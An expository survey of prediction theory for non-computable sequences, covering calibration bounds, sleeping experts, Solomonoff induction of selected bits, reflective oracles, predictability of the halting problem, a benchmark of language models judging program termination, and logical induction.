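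*Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026) outlines a proof by Sergiu Hart that shows why randomness is enough. If the forecaster knew the opponent's chance of choosing a 1 each time, it could state that chance, rounded to one of m evenly spaced values. The minimax theorem of game theory then implies that some randomised forecaster can do equally well without knowing the chance, although it doesn't give a quick way to find that forecaster.

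The same argument gives the size of the error. With m possible forecasts, rounding contributes about T/m over T bits. Chance fluctuations contribute about √(T/m) in each of the m groups, or √(mT) in total. The two contributions are equal when m is T^(1/3), which makes each about T^(2/3). For a million bits, that means 100 possible forecasts and an error of around 10,000, ignoring constant factors.

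The best exponent remained 2/3 for over two decades, until *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (Dagan and colleagues, 2024) lowered it by an unspecified amount. Dai and Fishelson reduced it to 0.66294, which would lower an error bound of 10,000 to about 9,500. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (2026) describes a forecaster that achieves an exponent below 2/3 and runs in a reasonable time. It also reports the best known lower bound, from Dagan and colleagues, which shows that no forecaster can get the exponent below 0.54389.

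A sceptic could also check calibration on part of the sequence, such as the bits that follow a 1. In *On Sequences with Non-Learnable Subsequences*, V'yugin (2008) reports that Alvaro Sandroni and colleagues built a randomised forecaster that passes any countable list of such checks, each made on the bits that a selection rule picks out. Only countably many selection rules are computable, so in principle one forecaster can pass the checks for all of them.

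V'yugin proves that no computable forecaster that bases each forecast only on the earlier bits can pass every computable check on every sequence. He describes a program that uses coin tosses to produce a sequence. With probability as close to 1 as we like, every computable randomised forecaster of this kind fails some computable check on that sequence, though different forecasters may fail different checks. Among the bits that the check selects, those with forecasts on one side of 1/2 show a total gap between forecasts and outcomes that keeps reaching at least 1/16 of the length of the whole sequence so far. A computable forecaster can still be calibrated on every sequence in Foster and Vohra's original sense, and can pass any list of checks that a program can generate, but it can't pass every computable check. Leshem's mixture has the same limit.

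### Choosing when to speak

All these forecasters must predict every bit. Drucker's *High-Confidence Predictions under Adversarial Uncertainty* considers a forecaster that makes only one prediction, of the form "a share p of the next N bits will be 1s", and chooses p, N and when to make it. For any positive ε and δ, such a forecaster can predict the share to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ on any fixed sequence.

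Let n be 4/(δε²), rounded up. The forecaster picks an integer R from 1 to n at random, divides the first 2^n bits into blocks of 2^R bits, and picks one block at random. It ignores everything before that block, reads the block's first half, and predicts that the second half will contain the same share of 1s.

This works because a sequence can't change much at every scale. Start with all 2^n bits and repeatedly move to the left or right half of the current block, at random, until one bit is left. The share of 1s in a block is the average of the shares in its two halves, so the expected change in the share at each step is zero, whatever the earlier steps were. The expected squares of the n changes therefore add up to the expected square of the total change, which is at most 1. So at a randomly chosen step the expected squared change is at most 1/n. Each change is half the difference between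 the two halves of a block, so the expected squared difference is at most 4/n. The chance of a difference of ε or more is then at most 4/(nε²), which is at most δ.

The sequence of doubling blocks 0, 11, 0000, … has no long-run frequency of 1s, but the share of 1s that the forecaster announces is still very likely to be right, because most short stretches lie within a single block. For Omega, the forecaster will usually announce a share near one half.

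Its weakness is the time it may take. For an accuracy of ten percentage points with 90% confidence, n is 4,000, and the forecaster may have to wait for at least 10^1200 bits. The sequence also has to be fixed beforehand, because someone who can choose the bits after hearing the announcement can easily make it false.

Drucker also asks when a forecaster can pick one moment and correctly predict that the next bit will be 0. This requires an assumption, since the sequence might be all 1s. If we know that at most one bit is a 1, choosing a moment at random from the first hundred places fails at most 1% of the time. Drucker's main result assumes only that the share of 1s so far keeps returning to ε or below, however irregularly. A randomised forecaster can then succeed with probability as close to 1 − ε as we like. It keeps a stack of chips that grows after 0s and shrinks after 1s, and it is more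 likely to make its prediction when the stack is higher. No forecaster can do better than 1 − ε if the bits are independent tosses of a coin that lands 1 with probability ε. If the assumption is wrong, the forecaster may never make a prediction, but its chance of predicting wrongly is still at most slightly above ε.

### What the guarantees leave out

Low regret does not mean few errors if all the experts are bad. On 101010…, a learner whose only experts are "always 0" and "always 1" will be wrong about half the time and have almost no regret, though a rule that alternates would make no errors. Adding experts raises the regret bound slowly. For 10,000 bits, it goes from 152 with 100 experts to 263 with a million. But the learner has to run them all, and someone has to have thought of a good expert or of a list that contains one.

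Calibration can be just as uninformative. Foster and Hart (2023) compare two forecasters in a place where it rains every other day. One forecasts 100% on rainy days and 0% on dry days, while the other forecasts 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second forecaster gives no information about which days will be rainy. The average squared difference between forecast and outcome does distinguish them, since it is 0 for the first and 0.25 for the second.

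Regret bounds have a further limitation when forecasts or actions affect what happens next. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues' bound still holds when the source reacts to the learner's forecasts, but it compares the learner with the experts only on the bits that actually occurred. Suppose a source produces 1s forever if the learner's first forecast gives 1 a probability above 50%, and fair coin tosses otherwise. A learner that starts at 40% gets coin tosses. Over 10,000 bits, it and the expert "always 1" each make about 5,000 errors, so the learner's regret is close to zero. If the learner had followed that expert from the first bit, it would have made no errors.

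## Can a learner use a rule that covers only part of the data?

An expert can have a poor record overall even if it is always right about some of the bits. For example, a rule for reading handwriting may match every image with the right letter but not help predict which image will come next. The doubled Omega is a simple case. Each even bit copies the digit of Omega before it, so the copy rule is always right about the even bits but doesn't help predict the odd ones.

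A partial rule is a program that takes the bits so far, always halts, and outputs 0, 1 or "no prediction". A sequence obeys the rule if all the rule's predictions are right. The copy rule outputs the last bit if the number of bits so far is odd, and otherwise makes no prediction.

Log loss shows whether a learner has found the copy rule, because only a learner that can distinguish the copied bits from the others can reduce its loss from 0.811 bits per bit, the minimum on the Omega-driven Markov sequence, to 0.5. The error rate can't be used for this because always repeating the last bit already gives the lowest possible rate, 25%, on this sequence as well as the Markov one.

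### How a mixture can overlook a perfect rule

The mixtures in the previous section consist of complete hypotheses, which give a probability for every bit. To include the copy rule in such a mixture, we must add a forecast for the odd bits, and a bad forecast there can hide the rule's perfect predictions of the even bits.

Suppose the odd bits are non-computable but 95% of them are 1s, and each even bit still copies the odd bit before it. A mixture starts with equal weights on two hypotheses. "Coin and copy" gives each odd bit a probability of 1/2 and predicts the copies with certainty, so it loses 1 bit per pair. "Mostly 1s" ignores the copying and gives every bit a 95% chance of being 1, but it loses only 0.573 bits per pair. After 100 pairs, "mostly 1s" has trillions of times the weight of "coin and copy". If the next odd bit is a 0, the mixture gives the correct copy a probability of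 only about 5%, even though the copy rule has never failed.

We could add a third hypothesis that combines the 95% forecast with the copy rule. This works here because a simple forecast describes the odd bits well. If no complete hypothesis on the list describes the odd bits well, we need a way to judge the copy rule only on the bits it predicts.

Online learning handles this with experts that may "sleep", or make no prediction, in some rounds. Kosoy (2017), in *Forecasting using incomplete models*, points out that learning to predict copied bits one at a time is a sleeping-experts problem. Whenever the copy rule sleeps, the learner counts the rule's loss as equal to its own, as Leshem's mixture does for experts that haven't joined yet. With two experts of equal weight, the learner's total log loss is at most 1 bit more than the rule's. The rule loses nothing on the copies, so its total equals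 the learner's loss on the odd bits. The learner therefore loses at most 1 bit on all the copies together, whatever the odd bits are. With 100 partial rules, the limit is about 6.6 bits.

A program can apply this method to any list of partial rules it can generate. But no program can list all computable partial rules, so only an ideal predictor could cover them all.

### The Solomonoff predictor learns the copies

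Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, listed as unsolved whether the Solomonoff predictor would learn the copy rule when the rest of the sequence was non-computable, even though any child would soon notice that the even bits are copies.

Solomonoff proved that if the bits come from a computable probability law, the predictor's forecasts approach that law's probabilities with probability one. The doubled Omega fits such a law, in which each odd bit is a coin toss and the next bit copies it. But convergence with probability one allows exceptions, and Hutter reports that it can fail on a Martin-Löf random sequence. Other choices of odd bits may fit no computable law. The dominance bound doesn't settle the question either. It keeps the predictor's total log loss within a constant of any computable predictor's, but gains on the odd bits could offset losses on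 the copies.

Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, proved that the normalised Solomonoff predictor can learn a rule that covers only part of the data. The ordinary predictor's probabilities for 0 and 1 can add up to less than 1, and the normalised version divides each by their sum. If a sequence obeys a computable partial rule that makes infinitely many predictions, the normalised predictor's probability for the correct bit approaches 1 at the positions the rule predicts. The other bits can be anything, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the predictor will get them right.

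The motivation was classification. Suppose the data alternate between images of handwritten characters and their correct labels. A fairly simple rule probably links each label to its image, but there is no reason to expect a simple or even computable law to determine which images appear.

The proof compares two probabilities. M(x) is the probability that the universal computer's output begins with x, and m(x) is the probability that it prints exactly x and halts. For a string of n 0s, M stays above a fixed positive value for every n, because one short program prints 0s forever. But m tends to zero as n grows, because a program that prints exactly n 0s and halts must specify n.

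Some programs print the first bits of our sequence correctly and then get a copy wrong. A machine can check their output against the copy rule and stop at the first violation, which turns each of them into a program that prints one finite string and halts. Their combined weight is therefore at most a constant times the value of m for that string. Changing the string's last bit takes only a little extra code, so this value is within a constant factor of m(x), where x is the sequence so far including the correct copy. The weight of the wrong copy is thus at most a constant times m(x), while the weight of the correct copy is M(x). The ratio m(x)/M(x) tends to zero along every infinite sequence, so the wrong copy's share does too. For the limit of this ratio, Lattimore and colleagues rely on an unpublished result by Steffen Lempp, Joseph Miller, Selwyn Ng and Dan Turetsky.

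The theorem also covers some rules that don't halt on every string, as long as they halt on every initial part of the actual sequence. It doesn't cover rules that abstain by running forever. One such rule runs the n-th program and predicts a 1 if that program halts. It correctly predicts every 1 in the halting sequence, but at each 0 it runs forever, so it never outputs that it has no prediction. Lattimore and colleagues suspect that the theorem is false for rules like this in general.

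### How the unnormalised predictor can fail

Without normalisation, the Solomonoff predictor can fail to learn the copy rule. Programs that stop printing after a string add weight to that string but not to either continuation, so their weight counts as probability that the sequence ends there.

Lattimore and colleagues show how to build a string after which this probability is close to 1. Their procedure starts with the empty string and approximates M from below. Whenever the approximation gives one way of continuing the string a weight above 2^(−100), the procedure adds the opposite bit. Each step excludes more than 2^(−100) of the total weight, so the procedure adds fewer than 2^100 bits and then runs forever without adding another. At that point, the two possible continuations have a combined weight of at most 2^(−99). The string has a much larger weight, because a program that builds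 it needs only these fixed instructions and the number 100, which takes about 13 bits to encode. Ignoring constant factors, the chance of any further bit is therefore about 10^(−26).

Joining strings of this kind, each made with a large enough number in place of 100, gives an infinite sequence on which the predictor repeatedly gives a probability near 1 that the data are about to end. Lattimore and colleagues then write every bit of this sequence twice. The probability the predictor gives to the correct copy keeps falling below some fixed level less than 1, so it never converges to 1.

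M assigns the lost probability to the sequence ending rather than to the wrong bit. The probability of the correct copy stays above some fixed positive number, while the probability of the wrong one tends to zero. A learner that picks the likelier of the two values will therefore get every copy right from some point on. The odd bits in this example were constructed to make M fail, so the proof doesn't show that M fails when the odd bits are Omega's digits.

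### How quickly it learns

The 2011 proof by Lattimore and colleagues didn't establish a rate of learning, and it relied on an unpublished result. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) could find no public version of that result. Their paper, *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, gives a different proof, which also limits how large the errors can be. The error on a bit is the probability that the normalised predictor gives to the wrong value.

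On a computable sequence with a program of k bits, the errors over the whole infinite sequence add up to at most k ln 2 plus a constant, or about 693 plus the constant for a 1,000-bit program. No such limit holds for the copy rule. Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove that, for arbitrarily large N, some string of length N that obeys the rule has summed errors of at least about log N / (log log N)². However, the sum of the squared errors stays below a fixed limit on every sequence that obeys the rule.

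For example, suppose the error on the i-th copy were 1/i. The errors on the first million copies would add up to about 14.4, and the sum would grow without limit, but the squared errors would never add up to more than 1.65. A learner that guessed at random using these probabilities would make about 14 wrong guesses on average in the first million copies, and would never stop making them. A learner that always picked the likelier value would be wrong at most twice. In general, if the squared errors add up to at most S, at most 4S of the errors can be 1/2 or larger, so the second learner makes only finitely many mistakes on the copies.

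The errors can shrink unevenly. Hutter notes that the predictor does worse at positions that are easy to describe. A program that follows the copy rule until position 2^20 and breaks it there can be very short, but a program that breaks it at a nearby position usually needs about 20 bits to specify where. The predictor therefore gives more weight to a break at 2^20 than at most nearby positions.

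Bauwens and Kuznetsov get their limits from a game between Alice and Bob. Alice places weights on strings, with a total of at most 1. Each weight represents the probability of breaking the rule at that point. Bob spreads one unit of probability over the strings, and a string's probability must be at least the total probability of its one-symbol continuations. Both players can only increase their numbers. Each string's ratio is Alice's weight divided by Bob's probability. Alice tries to make the sum of the squared ratios large along some infinite sequence, but Bob can always keep it below 268. If the ratios are not squared, Alice can force the sum to grow with the length of the strings.

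Bob manages this by waiting. In a simplified version of the game, he acts only when C strings, each extending the one before, all have ratios above 1/C. He then adds just enough probability along that path to bring one of the ratios down to 1/C. Adding δ covers δ/C of Alice's weight at each of the C strings, or δ in total. Alice has at most one unit of weight to place, so Bob never needs more than one unit of probability.

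Bob's strategy gives a hypothesis in the Solomonoff mixture. If the rule takes k bits to write, this hypothesis has a weight of about 2^(−k), so the predictor's errors can be up to about 2^k times the ratios in the game. This makes the bound on the squared errors exponential in k. For a computable sequence, the bound depends only on the logarithm of this factor. Bauwens and Kuznetsov don't know whether partial rules require an exponential bound.

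A much better error bound has been proved for classification than for general partial rules. If a k-bit program computes the correct labels within a fixed time bound, the squared errors on the labels add up to at most a constant times k³(log k)⁴. Ignoring constants, this formula gives about two billion for k = 100, whereas the one for general partial rules gives a 69-digit number. The bound is better because all classifiers make predictions at the same places, so the learner can take a majority vote. When the majority is wrong about a label, at least half of the remaining classifiers are eliminated, and 2^k classifiers can't be halved more than k times. General partial rules may make predictions at different places, so the learner can't use this kind of vote for them.

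Bauwens and Kuznetsov show that even in classification, the sum of the unsquared errors can grow without limit when the correct label is always 0. This happens because the predictor has to assign probabilities to the inputs as well as the labels. They also consider a version that takes the inputs as given and predicts only the labels. Its summed errors are at most k ln 2 plus a constant, the same limit as for a computable sequence. If we treat the odd bits of the doubled Omega as inputs, this version learns the copies within that limit, but we have to tell it beforehand which bits are inputs.

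### Rules as sets of probability laws

Many partial rules give only probabilities. For instance, each even bit might copy the bit before it 90% of the time, while the odd bits follow no known law. If the odd bits were Omega's digits and the copying errors were random, the lowest possible error rate would be 30%, the average of 50% on the odd bits and 10% on the even ones. Lattimore and colleagues left open whether the normalised Solomonoff predictor learns rules of this kind.

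Kosoy represents a partial rule by the set of all probability laws compatible with it, and calls this set an incomplete model. The model for the copy rule contains every law under which each even bit equals the previous bit with probability one. Under one of these laws the odd bits are fair coin tosses, under another they are all 1s, and under others no program could describe them. The set is convex, meaning that a mixture of any two laws in it is also in it. An incomplete model doesn't specify how probable each of its laws is.

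These models can also describe an expert that never sleeps but has only limited knowledge. In one of Kosoy's examples, there are three possible symbols, and each must have a probability of at least 0.1 at every step. This is true of any process seen through a sensor that reports a uniformly random symbol 30% of the time.

Kosoy proves that for any countable list of incomplete models, some forecaster learns every true model on the list, even when several are true at once. If the true law belongs to a model, the forecasts approach that model with probability one. This holds even if the law depends on the forecasts, provided it stays within the model. For the copy rule, the forecaster becomes confident about the next copy and about copies any fixed number of steps ahead.

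The forecasts are the prices in a market of imaginary gamblers. Suppose the market keeps giving the next copy a probability of 90%. A gambler who trusts the copy rule can pay 0.90 each time for a ticket that is worth 1 if the copy is correct, and make 0.10 on each one. But the market sets its prices so that the gamblers as a group can't make a net profit, which keeps each gambler's winnings bounded. The price of that ticket must therefore approach 1. Kosoy constructs suitable gamblers for every incomplete model and uses a fixed-point theorem to show that such prices exist, but doesn't address how long it would take to compute them.

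Kosoy and Alexander Appel later developed this approach into infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision-making in which an agent judges each course of action by its worst expected outcome over a set of laws.

### A predictor whose hypotheses can consult it

*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) extends the method of sleeping experts to an ideal predictor. When the copy rule makes no prediction, we want to use the predictor's own forecast instead. The completed hypothesis has to be in the predictor's mixture, so the hypotheses need access to the predictor's forecasts. The ordinary Solomonoff predictor doesn't allow this in general, because its hypotheses can't compute its forecasts.

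A reflective oracle lets a learner use a rule that covers only part of the data. Programs that toss coins can ask it questions, such as whether a given program outputs 1 with a probability above 50%, and the given program can consult the same oracle. Suppose a program asks this question about itself, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Its probability of outputting 1 can't be above 50%, because the oracle would then answer yes and the program would always output 0. The probability can't be below 50% either, because the program would then always output 1. It can be exactly 50%, because the oracle may then answer at random. Reflective oracles aren't computable, although a program can approximate a suitable one in the limit.

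With such an oracle, we can define a predictor that is one of the hypotheses in its own mixture. Kusum compares it with a hypothesis that follows the copy rule at even positions and repeats the predictor's own forecasts at odd ones. The two have the same loss on the odd bits, so the dominance bound applies to the copies alone, and the predictor's total log loss on them is at most the length of the rule's description plus a constant. If this bound is 100 bits, a learner that picks the more likely value makes at most 100 mistakes on the copies, whatever the odd bits are. The sum of the unsquared errors is also finite, whereas Bauwens and Kuznetsov showed that it can be infinite for the ordinary predictor.

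The same argument works for rules that give a range of probabilities. A rule might require the chance of a 1 after 00 to always be between 60% and 80%. The comparison hypothesis keeps the predictor's forecast if it lies in the permitted range and otherwise moves it to the nearest end. Kusum proves that for every law compatible with the rule, the forecasts approach the permitted range with probability one. With the same total of 100 bits, the expected number of forecasts that miss the range by more than ten percentage points is at most about 3,500.

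A range can also be a single value, so the theorem covers the rule that copies are right 90% of the time. This answers Lattimore and colleagues' question for the reflective predictor, but the question remains open for the ordinary one.

### An object that emits Omega's digits

People have debated online whether the Solomonoff predictor could handle a universe that contains something non-computable. Suppose astronomers find an object that emits the digits of Omega. Someone who believed the digits were Omega's could use them to work out which programs halt. Could the Solomonoff predictor also learn to use them?

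*polarized gamma rays and manifest infinity*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, contains an argument that the Solomonoff predictor could not use a rule that covers only part of the data. In the thought experiment, aliens sell us a sheet of paper with what they say are the first thousand bits of Omega. We verify the first few bits, and over the following generations a few more. A person would come to trust the sheet. But Omega is random, so according to this argument the predictor would still give the next bit on the sheet only a 50% chance of being correct, however many earlier bits had been verified.

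In *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, Dai (2009) asked how to handle uncertainty if no universal distribution could serve as a starting point. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied in the same thread that Solomonoff's distribution doesn't assume a computable universe. It is meant to do as well as any computable distribution someone might use to reason about the universe, even when they are reasoning about uncomputable things. Any computable method of prediction is one of the hypotheses in the mixture, so the dominance bound applies to it.

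This reply defeats the argument about the sheet. Omega's digits are unpredictable in advance, but the predictor has already seen them on the sheet, so it can predict the verified digits by copying them. Suppose the hypothesis "the verified digits will match the sheet" takes 50 bits more to write than one that treats them as coin tosses. After 50 matches the two hypotheses have equal weight, and after 60 the odds are about 1,000 to 1 in favour of the sheet. A person might be convinced sooner, but the predictor would also learn to trust the sheet.

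Using the digits to predict something else is harder. Suppose the object emits a stream of Omega's digits, and mathematicians occasionally prove whether a particular program halts. Since the first n digits determine which programs of up to n bits halt, a partial rule can use them to search for the answer. With false digits the search might never end, so the rule doesn't halt on every string. It halts whenever the digits are genuine, which is enough for Lattimore and colleagues' extended theorem. The normalised predictor therefore learns to predict the mathematicians' results from the object's digits. The dominance bound alone wouldn't guarantee this, because it limits only the total loss on everything observed. In practice, people could complete the search only for very short programs, since its running time grows faster than any computable function of n.

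The mixture still contains no hypothesis that the object will emit Omega's digits, because no effective hypothesis gives that infinite sequence positive probability. A person can state this belief in words, but it doesn't help a computable reasoner predict the next digit. The dominance reply also depends on human reasoning being computable. If people had some non-computable insight, the mixture wouldn't include it, so the bound wouldn't cover it. *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* lists as an open question whether Solomonoff's method represents ideal reasoning or only approximates it well enough.

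A simpler case avoids questions about halting and belief. Suppose two objects emit the same digits of Omega, the second always just after the first. Writing down their outputs in turn gives the doubled Omega. The normalised predictor assigns a probability approaching 1 to the second object repeating the first one's digit, without having to identify the digits as Omega's.

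## What regularities do real hard-to-compute sources show?

No program can predict Omega's digits better than chance, but the halting sequence, which contains the same information, has many patterns that a program can use. For example, programs without loops or recursion always halt. There are infinitely many of them, and a predictor can recognise them from their text and guess 1 with certainty.

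### A million answers in 20 bits

Most of the halting sequence is redundant. As explained earlier, a 20-bit count of how many of the first million programs halt is enough to work out which ones do.

*Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited* (Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen, 2015) shows that the number of halting programs of up to n bits in an optimal language has a Kolmogorov complexity of n, give or take a constant, so it can't be compressed much below n bits. A language is optimal if the shortest program for any string is at most a constant number of bits longer than in any other language. This is because the count lets us find everything that programs of up to n bits print, and then pick the first string that none of them prints. That string has a complexity above n, but we have described it using little more than the count, so the count must contain about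 n bits of information.

Omega's digits hold the same information without the redundancy, since they can't be compressed either.

Even if we know the count, we don't know how long the search will take. If a program could calculate, for every n, a time by which all the halting programs of up to n bits have stopped, we could solve the halting problem without the count by running every program of up to n bits for that long. The time needed therefore grows faster than any computable function of n.

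### Judging programs by their text

An algorithm that has only a program's text, and no feedback about other programs, must sometimes give a wrong answer or none about whether the program halts. Bienvenu and colleagues prove that in an optimal language, for any such algorithm, the share of wrong or missing answers among programs of up to n bits stays above some positive level once n is large enough.

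The proof again uses the count of halting programs. If an algorithm were wrong about only one program in 1,024, its predicted count would be close to the true one, and correcting it would take about 10 fewer bits than writing out the true count. An algorithm whose share of errors kept falling would save more and more bits, which is impossible because the count is incompressible. The same limit applies to randomized algorithms.

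The share of programs that halt does not converge either. For any computable sequence of estimates of this share, the error eventually stays above some positive constant.

Feedback can make a halting sequence much easier to predict. Bienvenu and colleagues describe an optimal language in which, alphabetically, the halting programs of each length come before the rest. Their theorem applies to this language, so every algorithm without feedback is wrong about a lasting share of the programs. But a predictor that sees the earlier answers can guess that the first program of each length halts and then repeat the previous answer, which gives at most one error per length. If every string of bits counts as a program, that is at most 20 errors on the 1,048,575 programs of up to 19 bits. The language is artificial, but it shows that limits on judging programs from their text alone need not apply to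 predicting the halting sequence with feedback.

### Languages in which almost every case is easy

Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013), in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, found that almost all cases of the halting problem are easy in a common model of computation. A program in this model is a table for a machine with n states that moves along a tape of 0s and 1s. For each state and tape symbol, the table gives a new state, a symbol to write and a direction to move. There are (4(n+1))^(2n) such tables, or 20,736 for two states. The machine starts at the left end of the tape. If it moves left from there, it falls off and the computation ends, which Hamkins and Miasnikov don't count as halting.

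As the number of states n grows, the share of programs that fall off the edge of the tape before repeating a state approaches 100%. Until a machine repeats a state, every table entry it uses is new, so across all programs its moves are like coin tosses. Half of the programs fall off at the first step, and if n is large, about 92% do so within 100 steps. A random walk eventually reaches the edge with probability one, and a machine with enough states is unlikely to repeat one before then. We can check whether a program does this by running it for at most n steps.

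If we list the programs by number of states, the error rate of a predictor that always guesses 0 therefore falls to zero on this halting sequence. If falling off counted as halting, always guessing 1 would do equally well. *Universality and Almost Decidability* (2015) calls such sets almost decidable, meaning that an algorithm can decide membership on some decidable collection of cases with density one (a collection whose share of the first N cases approaches 100% as N grows).

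We learn more from this about the tables than about halting. A typical large table consists almost entirely of entries that the machine never uses, so the tables aren't an optimal language. Hamkins and Miasnikov give the example of C++. If we count every text as a program, almost all programs are trivial because they contain syntax errors. Their proof fails when the tape extends forever in both directions, since the machine can't fall off. Bienvenu and colleagues still listed that case as open in 2015. Even with such a tape, about 13.5% of large tables have no entry that leads to the halt state, so the machine can't halt.

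### Waiting for a program to stop

One could also run a program for a long time and, if it hasn't stopped, guess that it never will. In *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt*, Calude and Stay compute a time limit after which the probability of later halting is as small as we like. But this probability is over random programs and random stopping times, and the result requires a computable distribution for the times.

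The result can't hold for the share of programs alone. Suppose we could compute, for every n and k, a time after which less than a fraction 2^(−k) of all n-bit programs would still halt. With k = n + 1, that is less than one program, so none would halt after that time, and we could solve the halting problem.

Calude and Stay also have a result that doesn't assume a distribution. If an n-bit program is still running after about 2^(2n) steps, it can halt only at a time that has an unusually short description, because the program helps to describe when it halts. Such times become rarer as they get larger. But a program may still halt at one of them, and even a number as large as 2^(2^1000) has a very short description.

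The waiting times are also far too long to be practical. A program that searches for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis takes 7,780 bits in one language that Calude and Stay cite, so this threshold would be more than 2^15,560 steps.

Calude, Dinneen and Shu, in *Computing A Glimpse of Randomness*, solved the halting problem for all programs of up to 84 bits, or 12 characters, in a simple language. They ran each program for up to 100 instructions and proved that those still running would never halt.

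### Language models and termination

Programs that people write tend to stop for a recognisable reason, such as a counter reaching a limit. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models identify these reasons in 2,328 C programs from the termination category of a 2025 software verification competition. About 66% halt on every input, and the rest run forever on at least one. The models could answer "terminates", "doesn't terminate" or "unknown".

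The competition awards 2 points for a correct "terminates" and deducts 32 for a wrong one, so the answer is worth giving only if it is more than 94% likely to be right. A wrong "doesn't terminate" loses 16 points. A correct one earns 1 point, but only if the model also supplies a witness (a graph that describes an infinite run of the program) that a checking tool accepts. To reduce heavily penalized errors, Sultan and colleagues sampled ten answers from each model and recorded "unknown" if the answers disagreed.

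| Model | Competition score | F1, terminating | F1, non-terminating | Valid witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3,520 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3,448 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 41% |
| CWM | 3,129 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 31% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2,895 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 546 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 27% |

The F1 scores are for single answers and combine the share of a model's verdicts that are right with the share of cases it finds. A perfect score is 1. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, would have placed second and third in the competition, behind the specialised tool PROTON.

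The last column gives the share of correct "doesn't terminate" answers that came with a valid witness. Even the best models failed to supply a valid witness in more than half of these answers, usually because the graph was well formed but described an impossible run. The models did better when Sultan and colleagues asked for a formula describing the inputs that make a program run forever, such as "x is negative and y is zero". Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave an exactly correct formula 87% of the time on 40 short programs and 77% of the time on 40 harder ones with products and squares.

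Scores fell as programs got longer, and GPT-5's errors were concentrated in programs that run several threads at once. Renaming the functions and variables made no difference, which is some evidence against memorisation.

The benchmark is biased because it includes only programs whose correct answer is known, so it can't measure how a model would do on programs nobody has been able to classify. The proportion of each answer also matters. Always answering "terminates" would be right 66% of the time on this benchmark, but *CWM* (2025) introduced a set of 230 Python programs on which it would be right exactly half the time.

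### Probabilities for questions not yet computed

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computable method that, unlike language models, has guarantees about its guesses. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, and revises those probabilities every day.

Like Kosoy's forecaster, the method uses the prices in an imaginary market as its probabilities. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. Meanwhile, a slow process keeps proving theorems. The method sets its prices so that no polynomial-time trading strategy with limited possible losses can make unlimited profits.

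One example is the statement "the n-th decimal digit of pi is a 7", for digits so remote that no fast method can predict them. If the price stayed at 5 cents as n grew, a trader could keep buying shares, and about one in ten would eventually pay $1 (assuming 7s are as common as they appear to be), for an average profit of 5 cents a share. If the price stayed at 15 cents, the trader could profit by selling. The prices of successive statements must therefore approach 10 cents. If some fast method could pick out the 7s, a trader could use it, and the prices would have to reflect its predictions too.

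Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015) had proposed this kind of behaviour as a minimum standard in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*. Their test uses a series of enormous powers of 3 whose first digits are too hard to compute. According to Benford's law, about 30.1% of them should begin with a 1, and the probability a good method assigns to a leading 1 should converge to that figure.

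Logical induction also learns patterns that hold without exception. Suppose a fast program lists provable statements whose proofs take longer and longer to find. From some day on, logical induction gives the n-th statement a probability close to 1 by day n, even if its proof would take until day 2^n to find. For example, if a fast program lists only programs that halt, running each one would prove that it halts, so logical induction learns to give halting a high probability long before the runs finish. If the listed programs never halt, it learns to give a high probability to the n-th one not halting within 2^n steps, or within any other computable limit.

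The share of true statements in a sequence doesn't always settle to a stable value. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a list of statements in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The statements in each block are either all true or all false, depending on a remote digit of pi. A probability of 50% is reasonable for each new block, but the share of true statements so far keeps swinging, so someone who checked the forecasts after a long true block would find them badly calibrated.

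Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical. It uses resources inefficiently and has no useful bound on how long it takes to learn a pattern. But it does prove that a reasoner can have well-founded probabilities for answers it can't yet compute.

### Why data can't prove non-computability

Pi is computable, but its digits may look the same to an observer as a non-computable sequence. A program can print any finite record, and any such record could also continue with Omega's digits, so an observer can't tell from a finite record whether the sequence is computable.

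*Experimentally Probing the Algorithmic Randomness and Incomputability of Quantum Randomness* (Abbott, Calude and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the difficulty with a box that outputs the binary digits of pi, starting from the ten-billionth. The output passes the standard statistical tests, so somebody who didn't know how the box worked would take it for an excellent source of randomness.

Every computable sequence fails the following formal test. With all programs numbered from 0, the n-th set of the test contains every sequence whose first e + n + 2 bits match the output of program e, for some e. A computable sequence is in every set, while a sequence of coin tosses is in the n-th set with probability at most 2^(−n−1). The test is useless in practice because its result on a finite record depends on an arbitrary numbering of the programs. Changing a few bits at the start of a sequence can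 also change that result, though it never changes whether the sequence is computable.

A short program that correctly predicts the next thousand bits of a source is strong evidence that the source follows a computable rule, at least for now, but if every program we try fails, we have ruled out only those programs.

### Tests of quantum random bits

Quantum measurements are the main physical candidate for a non-computable source. According to the standard interpretation of quantum mechanics, some outcomes are undetermined until the measurement. If each outcome is like a fair coin toss, an endless series of them would be non-computable with probability one. Abbott and colleagues report a stronger theoretical result for one type of device. Given some further assumptions about physics, no program could name infinitely many positions in the device's output and get every bit there right. The halting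 sequence doesn't have this property, because a program can list infinitely many programs that halt.

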